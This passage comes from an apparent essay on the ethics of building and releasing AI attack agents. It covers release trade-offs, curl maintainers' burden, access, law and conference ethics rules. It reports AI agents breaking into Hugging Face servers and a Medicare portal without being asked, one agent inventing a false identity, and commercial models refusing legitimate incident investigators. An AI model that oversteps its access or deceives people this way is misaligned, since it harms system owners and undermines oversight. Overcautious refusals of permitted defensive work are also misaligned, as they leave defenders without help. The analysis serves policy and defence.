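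Their other two main dilemmas divide the approaches in the same way. In the first, researchers could use stolen job applications to show that a company's hiring software is biased, although the applicants have asked for every copy to be deleted. Consequentialists would study the data because it could help many future applicants. Kantians would refuse because that would use the victims of the theft merely as a means. In the second, an employee reviewing a confidential conference paper learns of a serious flaw in their company's product. Telling the company would protect millions of users but break a promise to the paper's authors.

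In another scenario relevant to the 2026 incidents, researchers scan the internet despite knowing that the scan might crash some machines. In one version it crashes insulin pumps in hospitals, and in another, by luck, nothing crashes. Someone who judges only by actual results has to treat the two versions differently, while someone who judges by what the researchers could expect can condemn both. The second approach seems better for judging tests of attack agents, because the first would count a careless laboratory's tests as ethical whenever they happened to cause no harm.

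In the implant dilemma, the warning is itself the dangerous information, whereas for an offensive agent the two are largely separate. People have a claim to know that software can now break into machines like theirs, and the team can tell them by publishing a paper. People don't need the agent's prompts and code to decide whether to install their updates. Their right to know therefore supports disclosing the capability, but not releasing the agent.

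The two approaches can still disagree about the release. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an open release would help defenders prevent 1,000 break-ins and help criminals commit 50 others, against different victims. A release limited to vetted users would prevent 900 and enable 5. A consequentialist would choose the open release because its net gain is 950 rather than 895, but 45 more people would then be attacked with the team's own tool.

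A workable duty is to avoid exposing people to attack when another form of release would achieve most of the same good. In the example, this favours the vetted release. A duty never to contribute to harm would be too strict. It would rule out both releases, and it would also forbid publishing an ordinary flaw after a patch exists, because some owners never install patches.

The obvious objection is that the open release would have prevented 100 more break-ins, and those victims have rights too. Somebody who sees no moral difference between helping an attacker and failing to stop one should therefore release the code openly. Most people think helping is worse, at least when the numbers are fairly close, and that view makes the Menlo Report's respect for people outside the study easier to explain.

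The university team probably does not have to settle this. Defenders would lose little if the team withheld its code, so both approaches favour publishing only the paper, unless the scaffold adds almost nothing to what attackers can already do.

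## Justice: who gets the capability and who bears the cost

If the university team shares its code only with people it trusts, it has to choose those people, and it may leave out someone who needs the agent more than those it chose. The Menlo principle of justice covers decisions like this, although the working group was mainly thinking of research subjects, and the people affected by the team's agent are its users and victims.

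### From choosing subjects to choosing users

Under *The Menlo Report*, researchers should select subjects and distribute burdens and benefits fairly. They should not arbitrarily target people because of attributes such as religion, race, health, national origin, technical competency or socioeconomic status, or choose a group just because it is convenient. They may favour people who are willing to take part or who understand the technical issues. Burdens should fall mainly on those likely to benefit. In the Tuskegee study, by contrast, poor Black men were harmed by research that did not benefit them.

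The university team studied only its own machines, so it has not selected any research subjects. It could still be unfair in who gets to use the agent and who has to deal with the consequences. Maintainers have to fix the flaws that agents find, and system owners have to install the fixes or recover from break-ins, though most of these people will never read the team's paper.

Menlo's list of attributes is still useful, because almost any scheme for vetting users selects on technical competency, and often on nationality and wealth too. Menlo rules out only arbitrary selection. Competence affects whether someone can run an attack agent without breaking things, so it is a fair criterion for vetting. But the people who fail a competence test are often the ones who most need protection, and a fair scheme should include another way to help them.

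The Menlo Report lists individual need, effort, societal contribution and merit as criteria for sharing benefits, but does not rank them. For an attack agent, these criteria favour different people: a clinic with an old server by need, volunteers who maintain free software by effort, companies with widely used products by societal contribution, and skilled testers by merit. Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which gave selected defenders early access to a restricted model, mostly followed the criterion of societal contribution.

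### Who does the repairs

Some of the clearest evidence about the burden comes from curl, a free program and software library for transferring data over networks. In *The pressure* (2026), its founder, Daniel Stenberg, wrote that curl has perhaps thirty billion installations, in phones, cars, televisions and much else. A small team maintains it.

From 2019 the curl project ran a bug bounty, which pays people for reporting genuine security flaws. In *curl bug-bounty stats*, Stenberg counted 477 reports since the start, about six a month, of which 15.4% were genuine. In *Death by a thousand slops* (July 2025), he wrote that about 5% of that year's reports were genuine. About 20% of reports were "AI slop", plausible-looking text from a language model that described no real flaw.

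Happe and colleagues attribute the fall mostly to reports that AI had obviously made up, but Stenberg's numbers don't quite support this. Even without the reports that maintainers recognised as AI slop, only about 6% would have been genuine. The other bad reports came from people's own mistakes, or from AI use that maintainers suspected but could not prove.

The project ended the bounty on 1 February 2026. Reports then got much better, probably more because models had improved than because the bounty had ended. In *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), written in April, Stenberg reported that slop had stopped being a problem and that 15% to 16% of reports were again genuine. Nearly all of them involved AI. By May the project was getting more than one report a day.

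Better reports gave the maintainers more work. In the first half of 2025, they received two reports a week, of which 5% were genuine, or one real vulnerability every ten weeks. They now receive seven a week, of which 15% are genuine, or about one real vulnerability a week. Reports that weren't genuine also increased, from about two a week to six. Maintainers can close a bad report once they find the error, but for a real flaw they have to write a patch, work out which versions it affects and publish an advisory. Stenberg was spending almost all his days on this work, and his wife told him for the first time that she was worried about his hours.

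The curl team stopped accepting vulnerability reports throughout July, except from companies with paid support contracts. Stenberg (2026) called the pause possibly the project's best decision in a long while. He had thought it might persuade other companies to buy contracts, but none did, and he concluded that commercial users were not worried. They may also have been waiting for someone else to pay. Apple has shipped curl with every version of its Mac operating system since 2001 and has never sponsored the project.

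In October the maintainers passed some of the burden on to users. Stenberg explains in *Scrutinize our assessments* and an earlier post that curl now handles flaws of low and medium severity in public from the moment someone reports them, and keeps only more serious ones private until a fix is out. He hopes that outsiders will help with the work, but admits that attackers get a slightly longer window "at the expense of existing curl users". Curl made the change because it was receiving too many reports. More than 90% of those in recent years fell below high severity, so it has given up coordinated disclosure for most of what it receives.

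Maintainers can still want the reports. In November, Anthropic's free scanning service, which curl had asked to join, sent the project 45 claimed vulnerabilities in one email. Stenberg writes in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that 5 were genuine vulnerabilities, 36 were ordinary bugs and 3 were not bugs. The change recommended in the remaining report would have created the vulnerability it described. But an Anthropic researcher using the same service had already found one of curl's worst flaws in years, which in rare conditions could let a malicious server run code on a user's machine. The service therefore helps curl's users a great deal, while a few maintainers do most of the work.

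Firefox received many more fixes than curl with much less strain. It had 423 security fixes in April 2026, nearly twenty times its 2025 monthly average. More than 100 people contributed code, according to Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026). Outside reporters found only 41 of the 423 flaws. Mozilla's staff found the rest, mostly with AI, so they could remove duplicates, test each finding and decide what to look for next. Curl's maintainers get most of their reports from strangers, and refusing reports for a month was one of the few ways they could control the pace.

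Other large companies also sped up. Anthropic reported in May that one Palo Alto Networks release contained over five times as many patches as usual, and that Oracle was fixing flaws several times faster than before. *Patch Tuesday, May 2026 Edition* (Krebs, 2026) described near-record numbers of fixes or faster releases at Apple, Google and Microsoft. That same month, open-source maintainers had patched 97 of the 1,596 flaws Anthropic had reported to them, or 6%, according to company figures quoted on the Openwall (2026) security mailing list. Many of those reports were recent, but the share had reached only 12% by November.

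If burdens should fall on those who benefit, both the companies that use free software and the researchers who publish papers about its flaws should do more. Happe and colleagues want public money and practical help for maintainers. Stenberg advises people who find a flaw to explain it in a few sentences of their own, include a program that reproduces it, propose a patch, and ask how the project wants to receive further reports. This moves hours of work from maintainers to the person who gets the credit. A research group that uses an agent to look for flaws in free software should therefore budget for writing patches as well as running the agent.

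### Who may use the capability

Restricting access can be fair. A clinic that never updates its server won't use an attack agent to test its own security, so an open release only gives it more attackers. Happe and colleagues recommend that companies keep models with offensive abilities closed and check users' identities. They also favour open-weight models, because defenders can easily get and inspect them. These recommendations are hard to combine, since a model that can investigate attacks well usually contains a lot of knowledge about carrying them out.

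One argument against restriction is that small organisations cannot afford penetration tests, and agents could make testing cheap. A two-hour run of the agent cochise already costs less than $4 with a cheap model. But even if the agent is free to download, an organisation still needs someone who can set it up safely, understand what it finds and make the repairs, which costs more than running it.

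Nationality also affects who gets access. On OpenRouter, a service that connects users to many companies' models, American companies had over 52% of use in May 2026 and Chinese companies over 35%, according to figures Happe and colleagues cite. These figures exclude direct use of the companies' own services. A hospital in Kenya or Portugal that wants a strong model will therefore probably depend on a company in one of those two countries, and perhaps on that company's government. In April the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to give more companies access to Mythos. In June Anthropic gave access to more organisations, in more than 15 countries according to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, but most of the world was still left out.

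Happe and colleagues suggest international oversight modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, or public funding for locally trained models, though they think the political climate favours an arms race. For now, open-weight models are the easiest way for defenders to avoid needing a foreign company's permission. Many of the strongest are Chinese, so defenders elsewhere who use them still depend on another country for the next version.

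Private companies also decide who counts as a defender, and even an obvious candidate may not get access. Anthropic offered open-source projects access to Mythos through the Linux Foundation. Stenberg accepted and signed a contract but never received access. Weeks later, someone who already had it offered to scan curl, which runs on billions of devices, for him instead. He was happy with this, since he had little time to try the model himself, but he had to rely on someone else's choice of what to look for.

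In July, OpenAI's test agents broke into Hugging Face's servers. To reconstruct the attack, Hugging Face's staff had to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events. They first tried commercial models, but the safeguards blocked their requests, which contained real attack commands and exploit code. Hugging Face explained that these safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Fortune (2026) reported that the models were Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which "refused a large part of that work".

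The staff switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on their own machines. They finished in hours work that would usually take days, and no stolen login details left the company. Sherman (2026), in *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence*, points out that an American company had used a Chinese model to respond to an attack by American models. SANS, which trains security staff, thought the refusals deserved more attention than the break-in.

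Hugging Face itself wrote that its experience was not an argument against safeguards on commercial models, and advised defenders to have a capable model tested and ready before they need it. Better vetting might also help, but a company that applied for access only after discovering a break-in could still get it too late. Anthropic aims to approve incident investigators within two days, and the intruders moved through Hugging Face's systems over a single weekend. Companies with security departments are more likely to apply in advance.

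An open-weight model doesn't fully solve this for small organisations either. One reader of Hugging Face's disclosure asked whether a much smaller model would be good enough for a company that could not afford a powerful server. Another replied that GLM-5.2 could run on four small machines without costing a fortune. Even if that is right, the company still needs someone who knows how to use the model during an attack.

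### Whom an open release would protect

The total number of break-ins is not enough to judge whether a release is fair, as an invented example shows. Suppose 1,000 small organisations each have a 2% chance of a break-in per year, which doubles to 4% if criminals get a new attack agent. Two-thirds of the organisations install updates, and would also test themselves with the agent if they could get it. The other third do neither. Organisations that test themselves and fix what they find cut their risk from 4% to 1%.

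Under a restricted release, only large software companies get the agent. Their patches cut the risk by a quarter for the organisations that install updates.

| Expected break-ins per year | No release | Open release | Restricted, criminals have no equivalent | Restricted, criminals have an equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 667 organisations that update and would test | 13.3 | 6.7 | 10.0 | 20.0 |
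| 333 organisations that do neither | 6.7 | 13.3 | 6.7 | 13.3 |
| Total | 20.0 | 20.0 | 16.7 | 33.3 |

Open release halves the break-ins at the better-run organisations and doubles them at the others, leaving the total unchanged. Someone who only added up harms would be indifferent to it, but there is good reason to object on grounds of justice, because the second group is harmed by a release that benefits the first.

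Restricting access to the agent does better as long as criminals have nothing comparable. If they do, restriction gives the worst result in the table, because the organisations that would have used the agent to test their own systems cannot get it. The weaker third of organisations has 13.3 break-ins whenever criminals have such an agent, whatever the developers decide about access. More access would not help these organisations, but having someone install their updates would.

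It therefore matters most whether criminals already have an equivalent, which depends on the capability. They probably have something close for finding flaws in code. Over the 8 to 10 months before the Mythos scan, other AI tools had led to 200 to 300 bug fixes in curl. The Mythos scan then produced reports of five vulnerabilities and about twenty ordinary bugs. Curl's team accepted one of the five vulnerabilities, which was of low severity. Stenberg concluded that the excitement about the model was "primarily marketing", although he was judging from a single project where earlier tools had already found the easier flaws. The British government's tests found that Mythos had a clearer lead in carrying out a long attack.

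The number of organisations that would test themselves and make the repairs is much harder to estimate. Happe and colleagues expect cheaper testing to help organisations that cannot afford it now, but they don't estimate how many would use it. With the invented numbers, two-thirds of organisations would have to test and repair just to keep the total number of break-ins from rising. If only a tenth did so, there would be 37 break-ins instead of 20.

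One reason to expect a low share is the shortage of cybersecurity workers, which an industry estimate cited by Happe and colleagues puts at 4.7 million worldwide. Another is that an organisation may find a flaw it can't fix. Stenberg describes meeting a large American power company whose scanner had found an outdated copy of curl's library on its Windows machines. The company asked him to update it, but he couldn't, because another application had installed that copy and only that application's maker could safely replace it. Even this large company needed outside advice, and a small clinic would probably struggle more.

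Restricted access can benefit small organisations through software updates, so it protects them fairly well when they use mainstream software that updates automatically, and poorly otherwise. A clinic that lets Firefox update itself got April's 423 fixes without having to know about Mythos. It gets less help with software whose volunteer maintainers are behind on repairs, and none with a weak password or a mistake in its own network settings, which a penetration test might have caught.

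Figures exist for some of this, such as how quickly owners install patches and how many reported flaws maintainers have fixed. But these figures measure repairs, and the decision depends on how many break-ins the repairs prevent, and at which organisations. A health authority could get part of the answer with a trial. It could help a group of clinics with repairs, have an agent test half of them for flaws, and compare how many serious flaws remained in each half after six months. This would measure how much the agent helps defenders, but not how much it helps criminals.

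Until someone has better numbers, withholding a strong attack agent seems fairer than publishing it, provided that its makers pass on the benefits. The argument for withholding is weaker for models that are mainly useful for investigating attacks, since refusing defenders access can do immediate damage. It also no longer applies to an attack agent once criminals have something as good.

The university team should therefore write down its conditions for sharing the code before anyone asks for it. It could require users to show that they own the systems they want to test and can repair them. Giving the code only to friends at other universities would be easier, but the Menlo Report warns against that sort of convenient selection. The team could also offer to run the agent for a few local clinics that would never meet the conditions, and to help them fix what it finds.

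## Respect for law and public interest: legal limits, openness and accountability

Before the university team shares its code with anyone, it has to find out whether the law allows it to. This requirement falls under the fourth Menlo principle, respect for law and public interest, which has two applications: compliance, and transparency and accountability. Both are difficult with an attack agent, because legislators wrote few laws with such software in mind, and being completely open about the agent would mean releasing it.

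### Why law became a separate principle

Besides conflicts between countries' laws, *The Menlo Report* gives a more practical reason for separating law from beneficence. In network research, stakeholders are often hard to identify, and nobody can enforce a legal duty owed to people nobody can identify. Openness partly makes up for this. If a team publishes what it did and why, people it never thought of can discover that the research affects them, and object.

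Legal due diligence covers contracts and other private agreements as well as statutes. The working group gave researchers a long list of subjects to check, from identity theft and phishing to medical privacy, but did not expect them to reach legal conclusions themselves. The 2012 list omits export controls, which governments agreed to apply to some hacking tools in 2013. A team that relied on the list would miss one of the rules most likely to affect an attack agent.

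Approval from an ethics board does not guarantee that research is legal. The board can waive informed consent, but privacy and trespass laws may still require the system owner's permission.

When laws conflict with each other or with the public interest, the Menlo Report advises researchers to have an ethical justification for their actions and accept the consequences. It does not say what makes a justification good, but elsewhere it uses the law professor Stephen Carter's definition of integrity, which is working out what is right, doing it even if one suffers for it, and saying openly that one is doing so. By that standard, a researcher who secretly breaks a rule, even for a good cause, has not accepted responsibility.

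The weakness of this advice is that the consequences rarely fall on the researcher alone. If an agent deletes a hospital's records, the researcher's willingness to be punished does not help the hospital. The advice works better when breaking the rule mostly endangers the person who breaks it, as when someone warns a foreign software maker about a flaw without waiting for an export licence.

### Laws that affect testing

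Entering a computer system without permission is a crime in many countries. The main American statute is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), which does not stop the university team from attacking its own machines, or a company's machines with the company's permission.

*When Anti-Fraud Laws Become a Barrier to Computer Science Research* (Xiao, Sellars and Scheffler, 2025) describes how the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) has become less threatening to researchers. In 2021 the Supreme Court narrowed the law in *Van Buren v. United States*, holding that a police officer did not violate it when he took money to look up a licence plate in a database he was allowed to use. The next year the Justice Department adopted a policy of not prosecuting good-faith security research. The department can change that policy, and because it covers only prosecutions, companies can still sue.

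Another American statute, the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, prohibits getting around technical locks on copyrighted material such as software. It has exemptions for reverse engineering, encryption research and security testing, and the Library of Congress has added a broader one for security research.

Terms of service are contracts, so breaking them usually leads to a closed account or a lawsuit. They matter for agents that use closed-weight models, because every run depends on the provider's permission. Xiao and colleagues report that people studying generative AI have already received legal threats. Lawyers have developed arguments that such terms should not bind researchers, but it is unclear how far courts will accept them.

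These changes have led many researchers to believe that only civil lawsuits remain a risk. But Xiao and colleagues found that fraud law was the main obstacle to their planned study of online age checks, in which participants would try simple disguises and various identity cards. They had taken care never to enter a system without authorisation, but none of the usual exemptions covers fraud.

Their definition of deception includes false statements made by a system that a researcher controls and false statements made to a machine. Testing an attack agent could involve both. A team might tell a model that a test is authorised when it isn't, and the agent might then invent an identity to get past a person, as Mythos 5 did during the AI Security Institute's exercise. Wire fraud, the main federal offence, requires a scheme to obtain money or property, so deception alone is not enough. Most academic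 tests would probably not qualify, but an agent that uses a false name to obtain paid services comes closer.

### Laws that affect publishing and sharing

Some countries also restrict the supply of attack tools. Under section 3A of Britain's Computer Misuse Act, it is an offence to supply a program while believing that it is likely to be used for computer crime. If a team predicts criminal use in its written assessment of harms and publishes anyway, it has recorded evidence against itself. This gives teams a reason to leave the prediction out, but they should instead include it and take legal advice before publishing.

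Export controls apply when software crosses a border. The Wassenaar Arrangement is an agreement among about forty countries to coordinate export controls on weapons and dual-use goods. In 2013 its members added to the controlled items tools for creating, controlling or delivering "intrusion software", roughly meaning software that defeats a computer's protections to take data or run outside commands.

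Happe and colleagues recount that researchers, bug-bounty platforms and large vendors protested between 2015 and 2017. The original wording threatened routine work such as sharing vulnerabilities across borders, because someone might have needed a licence to explain a flaw to the foreign company that could fix it. The United States declined to implement that wording, and members later narrowed the controls. The revised list exempts technical information exchanged to disclose a vulnerability or respond to an incident.

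The university team could therefore report any flaws its agent found. It is less clear whether the team could share the agent itself, because software that writes and delivers exploits is close to what the controls describe. EU Regulation 2021/821 brings the Wassenaar list into European law and covers electronic transfers as well as physical exports. A team in Vienna could generally send a controlled tool to Lisbon without a licence, but might need one to send it to Nairobi.

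Both regimes generally exempt software in the public domain, meaning software that anyone can obtain and pass on without restriction. The team might therefore need a licence to email its agent to one vetted hospital abroad but not to post it on a public website, even though posting it is riskier because criminals could get it too. This difference is a poor reason to publish the code, but it does make restricted sharing slower and more expensive than open release. If the team avoids the problem by sharing only within its own country or the EU, it unfairly excludes defenders because of where they live.

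Happe and colleagues want any future export rules to exempt research explicitly and define controlled items narrowly, and they want security researchers to help draft them. For attack agents, a research exemption would help most if it covered sharing with vetted recipients.

### Research exemptions in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act regulates AI systems mainly according to their use. Its strictest requirements are for high-risk uses in areas such as critical infrastructure, education and employment, and it prohibits a few uses outright. Two exemptions cover most laboratory work:

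- Article 2(6) exempts systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development.
- Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a system is placed on the market or put into service. It does not exempt testing in real-world conditions.

The university team can rely on both while the agent stays in the laboratory. Happe and colleagues warn that an open-source release might count as putting the agent into service. The Act would then apply if the agent were classified as high-risk. They have a point, since a team can hardly claim that its agent serves only science once anyone can download it.

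But the Act has a separate exemption for free and open-source systems, which mainly excludes high-risk and prohibited ones. Whether a general attack agent is exempt therefore depends largely on its classification, and it does not fit neatly into the high-risk categories. The critical-infrastructure category, for example, covers AI that serves as a safety component in running a power or water supply, whereas an attack agent is built to break into systems. This leaves doubt about open-source release, but for this team it probably matters less than export controls. An exemption also would not establish that the agent is safe to release.

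### Who has to report a danger

None of the rules discussed so far requires anyone to tell the authorities about a dangerous capability. Two newer sets of rules do require reports, but only from developers of very large models.

| Law | Who must report | What they must report |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models (applied since August 2025) | Providers of models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes above 10²⁵ computing operations in training | That a model has reached the threshold, within two weeks; serious incidents, without undue delay |
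| California's SB 53 (in effect since January 2026) | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Critical safety incidents, within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury; the largest companies must also regularly send summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally |

Neither law applies to the university team, because it has not trained a model. Training at this scale costs far more than a university research group can spend. New York's RAISE Act, as first passed in 2025, also exempted universities doing academic research, and it is not due to take effect until 2027. These laws therefore do not require academic researchers who build attack agents to report them, though the researchers can do so through the voluntary channels.

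This leaves a gap when a scaffold makes an existing model much better at breaking into networks. The model's provider may not know, and the people who do know have no duty to report it. Both laws measure the computing power used to train a model, which a scaffold of a few hundred lines does not change. A reporting duty based on what an agent can do would close the gap, but legislators would have to set the threshold high enough to exempt students building weak agents for a course.

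### Accountability without publishing the code

For now, accountability for a published agent depends mostly on what researchers choose to disclose. *The Menlo Report* asks them to document their methods, ethical evaluations, data and results, and to make these available "responsibly in accordance with balancing risks and benefits". The principle of beneficence therefore limits openness. This limit is necessary, but a team could use it as an excuse to hide anything embarrassing.

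One way to prevent this is to decide separately whether to publish each kind of material. The ethical evaluation contains little that an attacker could use, so the team should nearly always publish it in full, including its reasons for withholding anything else. The team can also safely name the exact model versions it tested.

Happe and colleagues want the makers of attack tools to publish a safety review that explains which actions the scaffold is designed to refuse, which it cannot prevent, and how someone could misuse a modified version. The section about misuse should tell readers that an attacker can remove the safeguards, but they don't need a list of the lines to delete.

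The code is the hardest case. Other researchers need it to check the results properly, and the security conference USENIX expects authors to share it by default. But Happe and colleagues note that open code also shows attackers how to remove the safeguards. Publishing only a compiled program, which people cannot easily read, offers little protection because language models can now turn such programs back into source code.

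Researchers who withhold their code can still be accountable if somebody outside the team examines it and is free to say that the paper is wrong. The check can be small. Suppose a paper reports that an agent succeeds 30% of the time, when the true rate is 3%, and another laboratory does 20 independent runs. If the paper were right, the chance of at most one success would be less than 1%. At the true rate it is about 88%, so the laboratory would very probably catch the error. A dozen or two confidential runs cannot establish the rate precisely, but they can expose a badly exaggerated claim.

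This makes the team accountable to other scientists. It does less for the owners of machines that might be attacked, who did not choose the other laboratory and may be unable to judge its work. A clear public warning and a named person to answer questions would help them more. If the team shares its code on request, it should publish how many requests it has received and refused, with general reasons, and let people appeal to someone outside the team. Otherwise, outsiders cannot tell whether it is refusing requests to prevent crime or to hold back rivals.

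The team also needs to answer to someone who can overrule it. Happe and colleagues suggest giving ethics boards a specific mandate to assess, before publication, whether a new security model could spread dangerous abilities. They take the idea from dual-use research of concern, a set of rules for biological research that could help someone make a weapon. In their view, researchers should not openly publish a model that can sabotage critical infrastructure by itself, and should test it only in isolation.

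An ordinary ethics board would struggle with this, but one with two or three security researchers on it would do better. It could still be wrong or too cautious, and it would delay papers. A few weeks' delay seems reasonable for an agent whose release nobody can reverse.

### The Medicare breach

Accountability also includes what researchers do after something goes wrong. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a website run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, the country's public health insurance. The government learned of it in September. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs most of what happened from emails and messages tabled in parliament.

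| Date in Australia | What happened |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the Medicare statistics portal |
| 12 August | By this date, OpenAI's security team has documented the breach |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia |
| 11 September | The agency's staff notice the email |
| 15 September | They confirm the vulnerability |
| 24 September | The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, makes the breach public |

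OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from another Australian agency, then found a way to run commands on the Medicare server without a password. It read parts of internal files, retrieved some non-public data and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records. ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026) quotes the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, calling the information "not particularly sensitive".

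The direct damage was small, but the delay could have made it worse. Of the 83 days between the breach and the email, at least 29 came after OpenAI's staff had documented what happened. During that time, the company had a record of a serious flaw in a government server, and the server's owner did not know about it. Anyone else who found the flaw could have used it. OpenAI was in the same position as any researcher who discovers a vulnerability, but it had more responsibility because its own agent had exploited the flaw.

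According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), OpenAI said it had meant to give agencies a detailed account once its investigation was complete, and accepted that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. Wanting to get the facts right is understandable, especially as the company was reviewing billions of agent runs, but Services Australia needed only a paragraph naming the portal and the flaw to start checking or to take the portal offline.

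OpenAI also sent the message to an address meant for security tips from the public. Staff checked that address once a day and took almost 36 hours to notice the message, and the prime minister's office heard about it nine days after it arrived. *The Menlo Report* advises researchers to plan for recipients who differ in their ability or willingness to understand a warning and act on it. Here that would have meant telephoning the agency or its national cybersecurity authorities and making sure that someone had understood.

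In its *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet also found both the timing and the method of OpenAI's disclosure inadequate. It criticised the government too, because government procedures suited malicious attacks and were not designed to recognise a novel incident like this one. OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), writing that it "should have handled our response better". When an Australian inquiry questioned it, OpenAI also conceded that its first responses "fell short", according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026).

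An apology is only part of accountability, and it is unclear whether OpenAI can also be held legally accountable. Albanese said in September that an inquiry would consider whether prosecutors could charge OpenAI. In November a reporter asked whether the company had escaped charges because it had not technically broken the law, and he did not answer directly, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). One likely difficulty is that computer-misuse offences usually depend on what a person knew or intended, and Marles said nobody had asked the agent to break in.

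The reporting laws in Europe and California would probably not have helped either, even if they applied to an intrusion in Australia. They mainly cover deaths, serious injuries, major disruption to infrastructure and other events much more serious than copying some health-spending statistics.

Australia now plans to fill both gaps. PM&C recommended that the government consider mandatory reporting of AI incidents within a fixed time, including cases where an agent misbehaves without causing a disaster. The government has since announced a regulator that could penalise companies for failing to report cybersecurity incidents "rapidly", and it hopes to legislate in 2027. Information Age also describes a proposed "failure to prevent" offence, which would apply to a company that develops a model that causes harm, if the company did not take reasonable steps to prevent it. A prosecutor would then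 have to prove poor precautions rather than intent to break in. As reported, the offence is aimed at companies that develop models, so it might not cover a university team that had built only a scaffold.

Such penalties could discourage developers from looking for old incidents. Australian agencies learned of the breach only because OpenAI searched its records and told them. A sensible law would therefore punish a developer much less for an accident it reports promptly than for one it finds and keeps secret.

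The university team can prepare for this without waiting for a law. Before it runs the agent, it should list security contacts at its university, the model's provider and the national cybersecurity agency. If the agent reaches an outside machine, the team should call the machine's owner the same day, explain which system and flaw were involved, and send a full account later.

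## What security conferences require of authors

None of the reporting laws applies to the university team, so conference organisers are probably the first outsiders who can make it explain its decisions. A security conference's call for papers lists the conference's topics and its rules for authors. A programme committee of researchers reviews the submissions, and its chairs can reject a paper on ethical grounds. Over the past decade or so, organisers have turned much of the Menlo Report's advice into rules for authors.

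### From one sentence to a compulsory section

In *Reflection, Education, Consistency*, Hantke, Mrowczynski and colleagues (2026) traced this history at the four leading security conferences: USENIX Security, IEEE S&P, ACM CCS and NDSS. They read 99 calls for papers, the oldest from 1998, and 37 of the forms that reviewers fill in. They also interviewed 20 researchers, half of whom had chaired a programme committee, a track or an ethics committee.

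USENIX Security was the first of the four conferences to mention research ethics in its call for papers, in a single sentence in 2013. NDSS followed in 2015 and the other two in 2017. IEEE S&P was the first to name the Menlo Report, in 2022, ten years after the final version came out. Interviewees thought the report was hard to act on and too concerned with the problems of its time. But the conferences had grown too large to handle ethics the old way, by raising concerns when the whole committee met in one room. Submissions have more than doubled since 2020.

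IEEE S&P and USENIX set up research ethics committees in 2022, partly because of anger over the Linux study, which IEEE S&P had accepted. Reviewers flag a worrying paper, and one or two committee members read it and ask the authors questions. The committee can recommend rejection, but the programme chairs decide. NDSS now has such a committee too, while CCS leaves the job to its track chairs.

In 2025 USENIX became the first of the four to require an ethics section in every paper. Many authors were unprepared for this. Hantke and colleagues report a rejection rate above 20% in the first cycle, mainly because papers lacked the section, so the rate is a poor measure of how much unethical research people submitted.

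### The 2026 rules compared

The 2026 rules of USENIX, IEEE S&P (*IEEE Security and Privacy Symposium 2026*) and ACM CCS (*Call for Papers*) still differ a good deal.

| | USENIX Security | IEEE S&P | ACM CCS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethics section | Every paper, up to one page | Every paper, but it may consist of the word "None" | Papers with potential ethical concerns; authors in doubt should include one |
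| Stakeholder analysis | Yes, unless authors justify another method | Not required; authors are encouraged to read the Menlo Report | Follows USENIX's policy for detailed guidance |
| Harms and mitigations | All potential harms, including those the authors could not reduce | Mainly for vulnerabilities, human subjects and personal data | Risks against benefits, and steps to reduce harm |
| Dual use | Authors should consider good and bad uses from the choice of project onwards | No specific rule | Follows USENIX |
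| Ethics board | Approval does not replace the authors' own analysis | Authors of human-subjects research report any approval or waiver | Approval is neither strictly necessary nor always sufficient |
| Vulnerability disclosure | As soon as authors discover a flaw, unless they have strong reasons to wait | By the deadline for replying to reviewers | Suggested as a way to reduce harm; otherwise follows USENIX |
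| Code and data | Available at submission, or authors explain why not | Strongly encouraged | Available within three days of submission, or authors explain why not |

Hantke and colleagues describe USENIX as the only one of the four that requires an ethics section. IEEE S&P's 2026 call also requires one from every paper, but the university team could have filled it with one word. The team used no human subjects or personal data and found no new flaws, so it could honestly have believed it had nothing to report. The paper would then have gone to the ethics committee only if a reviewer had spotted a problem. USENIX would have required the same team to fill in the page.

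These differences can affect whether a paper is accepted. One person Hantke and colleagues interviewed had seen one of the four conferences reject a paper on ethical grounds and another accept it. Half of the interviewees also complained that the rules change from year to year, even at the same conference.

### What goes on USENIX's page

In 2025, USENIX offered its ethics guidelines as a possible starting point and did not insist that authors follow them precisely. For 2026, it made a stakeholder analysis the default. Authors list everyone the work may affect, including themselves and society at large. For each group, they describe the effects of doing the research and of publishing it, "now and in the future". They name the ethical principles they considered (USENIX suggests starting with Menlo's four) and cover violations of rights as well as tangible harm such as lost money.

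Authors then explain why they went ahead with the research and why they chose to publish it. If respect for persons and beneficence conflict, they have to say which they followed and why. USENIX reminds them that the most ethical choice is sometimes not to do a study or not to publish it. Treating the two decisions separately suits research on attack agents, because building an agent in an isolated laboratory is much easier to justify than releasing it.

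The guidelines also bar authors from relying on an ethics board's approval or on an earlier paper that did the same thing, since an action that was acceptable in the past may no longer be. A team could not justify releasing an agent in 2026 by pointing to one released in 2023, when models were far weaker. USENIX does not mention exchangeable models, but its request that authors consider future effects clearly covers them.

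USENIX can reject a paper on several ethical or related grounds:

- The ethics appendix is missing, inadequate or even wrongly titled.
- The authors found a vulnerability, did not report it before submission, and give no convincing reason.
- The authors withhold code or data without a satisfactory explanation.
- The committee has serious concerns about the research itself, whatever the appendix contains.

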